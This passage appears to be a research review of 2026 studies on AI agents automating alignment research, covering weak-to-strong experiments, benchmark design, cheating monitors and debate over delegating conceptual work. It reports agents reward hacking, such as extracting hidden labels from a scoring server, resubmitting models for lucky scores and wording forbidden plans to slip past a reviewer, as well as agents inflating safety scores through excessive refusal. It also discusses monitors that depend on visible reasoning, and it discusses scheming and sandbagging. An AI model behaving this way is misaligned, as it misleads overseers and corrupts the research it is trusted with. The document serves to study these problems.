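5. It treats the trained student's predictions as an improved first guess, estimates the teacher's error rates again and recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A only a 30% chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. On examples of this kind, the teacher might pick A 80% of the time when A really is better and 40% of the time when B is. The probability that A is better is then

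(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%.

If the teacher were more reliable, with rates of 95% and 5%, the same label would raise the probability to 89%. The student therefore follows the teacher closely where the teacher is reliable and mostly ignores it elsewhere.

The agent adapted expectation–maximisation, a decades-old statistical technique, to this problem. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but thought a few were "alien", such as a method that selected training examples by comparing the teacher's labels with patterns in the strong model's internal representations. Several of the agents' successes came in directions the team had expected to fail. The researchers could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

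A commenter in *openai superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a LessWrong discussion of the original OpenAI paper, argued that if the strong model can already do much of the task after seeing a few examples, the teacher may only be drawing out knowledge the model already has. This objection also applies to the method above, which begins with the strong model's own opinion. Drawing out such knowledge is still useful, and Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed it. But a high PGR is then weak evidence about tasks the strong model hasn't learned, or about models that conceal what they know.

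### Mixed results on other tasks

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging the correctness of mathematics solutions and of computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it left the student worse than its teacher. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code.

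The team also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The full report identifies the method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, described above, so the test is not evidence that the 0.97 method would fail on a production model. Anthropic's summary, however, says the team tested its most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production.

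Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little information out of the production model because they asked for its preferences in only one simple way. They also accept a more general explanation, that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. The gains shrank as the setting changed, but the mathematics result is hard to explain as a quirk of the chat data.

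### Whether the two researchers had a fair chance

The two researchers spent their week tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours between them, compared with the agents' 800. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments, but nobody has tested this.

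For a laboratory deciding how to spend its money, being able to run more experiments is part of the agents' advantage. An agent can run them day and night for $22 an hour, which few research teams could match. But the comparison is poor evidence that the agents had better ideas, because they had many more chances to find out which ideas worked.

The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit predictions as often as they wanted, and so chose their methods partly by their scores on the test itself. This favours the agents that submit most often. The inflation probably doesn't account for most of the gap between 0.23 and 0.97, since the best method also did well on mathematics.

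### Ten measurable alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues replaced the single laboratory problem with ten kinds of bad behaviour that users might encounter. They used small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and for each behaviour they picked a model with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth | Repeated pushback over several turns |
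| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised by an attack | An unfamiliar type of attack |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data the model is processing | A model that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Unfamiliar text games |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false | Different incentives to deceive |
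| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
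| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

People chose three to five benchmarks for each failure and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each. A method's score on a benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40%, 60% and 90% of the gap on three benchmarks would score the cube root of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9, which is 60%. If it made no progress on one of them, its overall score would be zero.

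Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and another copy of the model checked the code against the rules. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Training with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

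According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with sycophancy at the low end. The best method for deception used the small model's own knowledge. Such a model may state a fact correctly when asked neutrally but contradict it when a user offers a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. The agent trained the model to give its neutral answer under such pressure too.

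This training could have taught the model to contradict everything, so the agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. One passage might say that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other that Sydney is. The model had to continue from the first and correct the second, which required it to learn to respond to whether the statement was true.

Most of the methods were refinements of published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% taught it to prefer one response over another. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose methods that a language model judged to be novel. These did at least as well as the ordinary methods on the main score. In a separate conversational test, the models trained with them were much safer on power seeking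 but worse on sycophancy, so the novel methods weren't reliably better.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, school-level mathematics or following instructions, but this check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The safer models' instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a fall in every case suggests a real loss.

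### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods under the same rules. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

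The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, their best method closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. That comparison exaggerates the agents' lead because it sets their best method against the average human one. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best deception method also did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller advantage.

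The researchers could not run any experiments, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. This difference mattered even more because a promising idea scored zero if it failed to improve one benchmark or damaged the model's general abilities. Only the agents could find the problem, adjust a setting and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas may have worked with one small correction.

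The best human and agent proposals for deception support this explanation, because both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The person planned to focus on prompts where the model gave in, while the agent used its matched true and false statements and had been able to test its idea.

Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They don't treat it as a direct contest between people and agents. They note that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who might have more time and better resources. Using the model cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

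### Whether agents need people to set their direction

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. On one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The other team got no suggestions, and its agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. This team scored just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline, while the team with suggestions scored 0.97. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference.

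In informal tests during development, more detailed guidance made the agents do worse. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice. Agents with more freedom started with experiments that needed few resources and dropped ideas that did not work.

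Chen and colleagues found no such benefit from human direction. They started 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas and let 30 others choose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea. The team explored a wider range of methods at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and its final score was no better.

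Several differences could explain why direction helped in April but not in August. The August agents all started from a survey of the literature, which may have given them enough variety already. They also received specific ideas instead of vague areas to explore, worked on different problems and used a newer model. Because the survey gave both August groups many human ideas, Chen and colleagues tested only whether one more idea from a person helped, not whether human ideas are useful at all.

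### How the choice of benchmarks affected the results

People influenced the August results most through the benchmarks they chose. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The agents had raised the benchmark score without making the model much more resistant to prompt injection in general.

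The team repeated the test on jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents and gave each group a different benchmark. Every group raised the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero. The agents could also raise their scores by making the model refuse more often. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

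Refusal was also the main problem when the team asked agents to reduce ten failures at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents improved both models, but the refusal check rejected attempts that scored much higher than the accepted ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the top-scoring rejected attempt closed 58% of the gap on self-harm, while the best accepted attempt closed 13%. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer partly because it refused more requests.

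Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The August results support this for problems that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmarks will lead to general improvements, so they recommend using as many as possible.

### Hidden tests, conversations and larger models

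When the agents worked on several benchmarks at once, their methods transferred better. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the team applied its selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The most demanding test was Petri, an automated audit in which an auditor model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and tries to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to decide which methods to report, but in the main experiments they did not use Petri for this. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every type of failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so the audit could miss problems that Claude models tend to overlook.

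A smaller check suggests that the highest scores added little. On deception, the untrained model received a Petri rating of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the rating to 5.4 and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, a middling method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the best one lowered it to 2.1. One would expect this pattern if a score gradually stops tracking what it is meant to measure. But the team checked only four methods for each of two failures, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

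### Aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tested whether one model could help align a stronger one, by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve the Petri score of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been trained on some alignment-related data but had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

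In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. This was the most realistic of the experiments, and it suggests that agents can already do a useful part of the work of aligning a commercial model.

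The two figures aren't fully comparable, however, because the agent chose its solution based on its result in the same audit that produced the final score, which favours that solution over the released model. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than the model it was training (156 versus 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks), so the experiment is only weak evidence about supervising a model much more capable than the supervisor.

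In its summary, Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's usual procedure. That comparison is misleading because the usual procedure has to produce a model that behaves well in every situation the company cares about, while the agent had to reduce only ten measured failures. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

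### How the agents gamed their scores

In both studies, some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In April, agents found accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was impractically strict, at around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

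Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. But the agents found so many ways to bypass the teacher on mathematics and code that the team used only the chat task for the main search.

When the task was to judge whether a piece of code was correct, some agents wrote tests and ran the code, which would have been good practice in another setting. It counted as cheating here because the researchers wanted to learn how to train a model from a weak teacher's labels, and the score did not reflect that aim.

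Chen and colleagues made cheating harder by having agents submit trained models instead of predictions and by using file permissions to keep the hidden tests out of reach. After the runs, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or described a forbidden plan in a way meant to get it past the reviewer. The team reported no methods from these 39 attempts.

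The true rate could be higher, because it includes only the cases the monitor recognised. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Agents that did try hard could tamper with the scoring or manipulate the evaluations.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of reward hacking in machine learning tasks, argues that automated research is especially prone to the problem because research agents can take a wide range of actions, pursue goals that are hard to specify, and have broad permissions on the computers they use. Difficult tasks may increase the risk. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default.

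### Failures that nobody can measure yet

In its blog version of the August study, Anthropic says an "objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more carefully to evaluations specified in advance. People chose those evaluations, and language models graded some of them, so human and machine judgement still affected the result.

Some dangerous failures are too new, too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have studied them, so they have no benchmark and agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which failures will appear in the next one. They also propose a system that would turn a few recorded cases of a new failure into a realistic test. Both ideas still depend on recognising what counts as a failure.

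The team also did not check whether its improvements would survive the further training on other tasks that commercial models usually undergo. Its agents learned quickly because each experiment needed only about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, and agents studying those would get far fewer attempts because each run would take so long. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

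## Studies of who chooses the question and the measure

Researchers can fairly easily measure how much AI helps with research once someone has chosen the task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

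That pilot used time as its score. No comparable score exists for the earlier steps of research, such as choosing a problem, thinking of an idea worth testing and designing the measure. To test models on these steps, researchers have to rely on judges, who may disagree, or on indirect signs of quality.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottlenecks in alignment research are formalization (turning a vague worry into a precise question) and judgement about which directions matter. For example, researchers who study a model's "persona" have to decide whether it is a cluster in the model's internal activations, a hidden factor behind its behaviour, or something else. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI could suggest 20 possible definitions but people would have to pick the one that captured the concern, and expected no big change within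 18 months. Africa also called the quantitative evidence on models' ability to formalize "thin".

### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts can rate a research idea in minutes, but their ratings may not predict whether it will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and others from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed.

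| Rating | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, expert reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than people's on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the model's ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that people had better ideas, but much stronger evidence that the reviewers had overrated the model's ideas.

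The reviewers probably became stricter once they had real results to look at, but they judged the human ideas by the same standard, and the scores for those ideas barely changed except on the overall rating. Si and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the people running the experiments had changed the ideas.

Part of the drop may come from how the program picked its ideas. It generated about 4,000 candidates per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Ranking thousands of untested ideas favours those that look better than they are. A person who wrote down thousands of ideas and kept the most impressive ones would have the same problem.

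The models in this study are more than a year and a half old. Newer models did better in the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, but that experiment tested whether models can find ways to raise a given score, which is narrower than whether they have good research ideas.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole range of ideas that models produce with the ideas in papers by people. This can show whether models keep returning to a few types of idea, which ratings of single ideas would miss. It can't show which ideas are better, because an idea that no human paper contains might be bad or valuable.

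The same paper cites evidence that AI reviewers put too much weight on technical validity and less weight on novelty than expert reviewers do. Studies that use models to judge research ideas could therefore miss novelty, which experts care about.

### Agents that design benchmarks

In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues, a team based mainly at Meta, tested whether an agent could design the measure itself. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they had an agent running Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research agents in a four-step process.

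1. The agent decides what ability to measure and writes ten tasks, with grading rules and a reference solution. The reference solution must score at least 0.9 under those rules, as a check that the tasks are solvable.
2. Two solver agents attempt the tasks, one running Muse Spark and the other a weaker model called Muse Glimmer. Muse Spark grades their answers.
3. Muse Spark also reviews the benchmark. It checks, for instance, whether the tasks are feasible and whether they measure the intended ability.
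4. The agent revises the hardest version that has passed review so far. It gets ten rounds in all.

Li and colleagues wanted low solver scores because a benchmark that every model passes doesn't show how they differ. But a broken or impossible task also produces a low score, so the review matters. It also caught faults that made tasks too easy. In one case, the agent had left the answers in files that the solvers could read. In another, it cited a textbook chapter on causal inference but had saved the homepage of a school of public health.

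The researchers varied how much direction the agent got. In one run it got none and chose its own subject. In another, a person stated in one sentence what to measure. In a third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The two runs with human direction produced a benchmark about peer review, in which a model must decide whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. The table gives the solvers' scores out of 100, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

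| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 were not used in the revisions, so the agent had done more than find tasks that happened to confuse the models it was working with. The effect was smaller on a second benchmark, which tests whether an agent avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. Replacing one sentence of direction with detailed direction lowered Nemotron's score from 75.4 to 52, but that of Opus 5, a much stronger model, only from 90.7 to 84.4.

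Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming the idea. But on the peer-review benchmark, naming the subject in one sentence made little difference to three of the four models. The big improvement came from combining detailed instructions with hand-picked sources, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The agent without direction also made only one run, on a different subject, so its high scores may partly reflect an easy subject. If it did pick too easy a subject, though, that would itself be a failure to choose a good question.

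A third benchmark, about repairing faulty training code, provides a cleaner comparison. After five rounds Muse Spark was still scoring above 92, and the agent's revisions were no longer lowering the model's score. The team then split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to set jobs lasting several hours, to use complete source files instead of excerpts, and to test how the repaired program behaved. The other continued without help. Muse Spark ended at 64.2 with the person's guidance and 88.1 without it, and Nemotron at 48.8 and 83.8.

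These instructions were about how to turn the idea into a good test, which is part of what Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual work. None of them changed what the benchmark measured. The result comes from a single split run, but the difference is large and suggests that expert advice can still be valuable well after someone has chosen the subject.

In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, vague directions helped agents and detailed guidance made them do worse. One possible reason is that those agents could see from a score which ideas worked, so detailed instructions mostly hindered them. A low solver score gives much less information about whether a benchmark is good.

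The benchmark experiment also used one model, Muse Spark, to write the benchmarks, attempt them, grade the answers and review the quality, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. The outside solvers help confirm that the benchmarks were hard, but not that they were worth building. Li and colleagues write that they don't yet know how to delegate judging which problems are meaningful, though they expect agents to need less help as models improve.

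### Finding the commands that game a score

Anyone who designs a measure has to be able to recognise when an agent has cheated to raise its score. Li and colleagues tested whether models can do this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of agents doing machine learning research. Each record contains at least one command that games the score, and a monitoring model must read the whole record and name the exact commands at fault. In one example, an agent edits the grading program to keep the best of several runs instead of the average. In another, an agent asked to make a language model run faster returns meaningless text during the speed test.

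The typical record is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which games the score. The monitor can't find that command by searching for suspicious words, because the same command might be legitimate in another task, so it has to take the task's purpose into account.

HackBench scores monitors with F1, which combines the share of flagged commands that are really at fault (precision) with the share of faulty commands that the monitor finds (recall). Suppose a record has three faulty commands, and a monitor flags four commands, two of them correctly. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 67%, and its F1 is

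2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 57%.

Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor, with an average F1 of about 65%. Muse Wonder reached 61%, and the other six models scored below 53%. Opus 5 found about 73% of the faulty commands in the average record.

These figures don't measure what share of cheating runs a monitor would catch in practice. A laboratory might only need the monitor to flag that something is wrong with a run, which is easier than identifying the exact command. Every record in the test contains cheating, so the scores also don't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

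The cheating in 128 of the records is also artificial. Agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, so the team had a model insert commands into honest runs and adjust the later output to match. The other 41 cases occurred naturally, but the team found them by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records and then having people check its findings, so any cheating too subtle for the model to detect would be missing.

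### Progress with and without a clear score

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research concerns tasks with a clear score. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

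According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, but different ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

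Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A doubling in the pace of benchmark progress therefore doesn't mean that models are improving twice as fast at choosing research questions.

Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set, and on more open-ended ones. The models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, and also improved on tasks that are hard to score.

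One of these tasks was to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The two results need not conflict, since a design can meet a minimum standard without METR wanting to use it.

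Models' evaluation designs got better within a year, which is evidence against a fixed boundary between work that machines can learn and work they can't. If models could improve only where a program scores their answers, newer ones would write better code but their evaluation designs would be as bad as before. Either training on checkable tasks also improves judgement to some extent, or developers have found other ways to train it. In both cases, the lack of an automatic score slows progress but doesn't prevent it.

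It is less clear from the grades which ability improved. Designing an evaluation involves writing clear instructions and working code as well as deciding what to measure, and models may have improved mainly at the first two. Graders may also give a polished proposal more credit than its idea deserves, and researchers at a different organisation might have graded by a different standard. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet say whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their coding.

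Benchmarks can also overstate what agents do in ordinary research. METR's widely shared chart measures the tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on this chart with data from inside two companies. The projected task lengths were 33 times those that agents completed with 80% reliability at OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. These ratios use METR task lengths estimated from a general index of ability, so they don't directly compare the company data with METR's own test results. But OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

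Unclear goals are only part of the reason agents fail, because they can also struggle with tasks whose score is fairly clear. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Programmers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

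### Tests of philosophical judgement

Some alignment questions, such as what it would mean for a model to be honest or to share someone's values, are close to philosophy. METR tested a small part of the ability to answer them by having models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than humans.

A test like this is hard to grade because no proof checker or experiment can settle how good a philosophical argument is, so the answer key usually has to come from people. A model that correctly identifies a flaw the experts missed would then lose points. If the experts disagree with one another, even a perfect judge would get a mediocre score, so a fair test has to compare how closely the model agrees with the experts to how closely they agree with each other.

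Such a comparison is still useful, because a model that agrees with experts much less than the experts agree with each other is probably missing something. But scoring an argument is a different skill from inventing one. A philosopher can recognise a brilliant objection they couldn't have thought of, and a model might produce one among hundreds of bad objections without being able to tell which it was.

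Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment with homology came closer to testing invention, but they knew the right concept beforehand. Graders of a new concept would have no known answer to compare it with, and would have to judge whether it was worth having.

In automated alignment research, judging arguments may matter as much as producing them. Agents can already generate far more proposals than people can read. If agents are worse than people at telling which arguments are sound, a laboratory can't safely let them choose among the proposals, and its experts' time will limit how many it can use.

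## Arguments over delegating research that is hard to check

Deciding what a body of alignment results implies about the next model takes expert judgement, unlike checking a proof or scoring a benchmark, which a program can do. Much of the disagreement over automating alignment research is about whether laboratories can safely delegate that judgement to AI agents, and how they would find out if the agents judged wrongly.

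In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects AI to become capable enough to do alignment research. He thinks any system able to escape human control could probably also do this research as well as the best human experts. The difficulty is getting the research from it safely, which depends largely on how well people can evaluate the work. Developers can train a system directly on a reliable evaluation, or use one to find out which changes help. Without a reliable one, they may reward work that flatters their own views or games the evaluation, or they may be unable to judge the work at all.

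### Automating the checkable research first

Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they track a single number, such as a model's error when it predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, but further experiments or mathematical checks help settle disagreements. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, speculation about the future, and the parts of alignment research that describe possible threats, propose methods nobody can test yet, formalize concepts such as agency, or combine evidence into an overall case for safety. People have a strong record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy, where disagreements persist.

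He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Another team penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that the model hid its reward hacking instead of stopping. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and change a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

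His argument for automation has four steps.

1. People can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate other sciences, so developers can automate it first.
2. The automated researchers run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating research, including new ones they propose themselves.
3. The best of these methods let people evaluate conceptual research well enough to automate that too.
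4. Agents that can do both help solve the remaining problems of aligning superintelligence.

For the second step, developers might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields, who can't evaluate string theory themselves, to work with the model on the same problems. If a method of oversight reliably leads these physicists to the known results, it may also work where nobody knows the answer. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them unaided can find them with AI help.

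Agents could also study how well a model's abilities carry over to harder tasks. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence about how the model will do at level 3.

The plan uses AI that can't yet do conceptual research to build AI that can, which may seem circular. Carlsmith compares it to building an AI that automates physics, whose developers wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics themselves. The comparison supports the first step better than the third. Developers could check an AI physicist's predictions against experiments, but conceptual research, as he defines it, has no such check.

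### Where the plan could fail

The 2026 experiments support only part of the first step. Agents improved scores that people had chosen, which is the easiest kind of work to evaluate in Carlsmith's scheme. Normal science also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and people at OpenAI were still making most of those decisions in the summer.

The third step could fail if better evaluation methods don't help enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems split it into small pieces and debated the difficult points. Experts judging superhuman research might be in the same position. He thinks evaluating research at the level of the best human experts should be much easier, and that is all this stage of the plan requires. Even when philosophers disagree about a conclusion,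 they often agree on whether an argument for it is good, so researchers could at least test their methods on narrow questions.

He is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems elsewhere. An AI that games its evaluations is also bad at designing better AI or curing diseases, so companies have a strong financial incentive to fix the problem. But mistakes in those fields usually do less harm. If a training run fails, the company can try again, whereas a flaw in the case for a model's safety might lead to a catastrophe. Companies may also solve the problem late, when AI systems are already much more powerful and more likely to scheme.

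Scheming could undermine every step. A scheming agent might sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. It might also behave well on tasks people can grade so that they trust it with tasks they can't, which would invalidate the experiments with difficulty levels. Scientists have rarely had to evaluate work by skilled colleagues who were trying to mislead them. Carlsmith would prefer not to use schemers at all. If developers had to, he thinks they should do so only temporarily. He is more optimistic about getting empirical work from them safely, because people can check it more strictly.

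The plan also needs data, effort, computing power and time. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to grade new work. Even good automated researchers might not have enough time if AI progress is very fast. Carlsmith offers no answer beyond investing the resources and slowing AI development to gain time. A plan like this can easily run short of resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

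### Whether experiments can replace conceptual thinking

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. In his comment on the essay (in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*), he described a problem he had run into the week before. He wanted to know how long neurons take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

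As far as Wentworth could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between two neurons. The researchers had assumed that it clears mainly because neurons reabsorb it. He thinks it mostly diffuses out of the gap, so the experiment measured diffusion rather than reabsorption.

He imagines a scientist called Emma who believes only in experiments. Emma would repeat both measurements and get the same two numbers. She might try other methods and find that most give about 10 milliseconds. But it wouldn't occur to her that the 1-millisecond experiment was measuring something else, so she would conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method.

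An AI that learned mainly from experimental feedback might have the same weakness. Wentworth thinks such training won't produce a good scientist unless it happens to teach conceptual thinking too. If he is right, Carlsmith's first step requires some of the ability that the third step is meant to provide.

Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people evaluate a claim, not on the thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. Similarly, if an AI suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measured diffusion, researchers could probably test the idea. Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking. He saw this as a reason for optimism, because companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good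 at such thinking.

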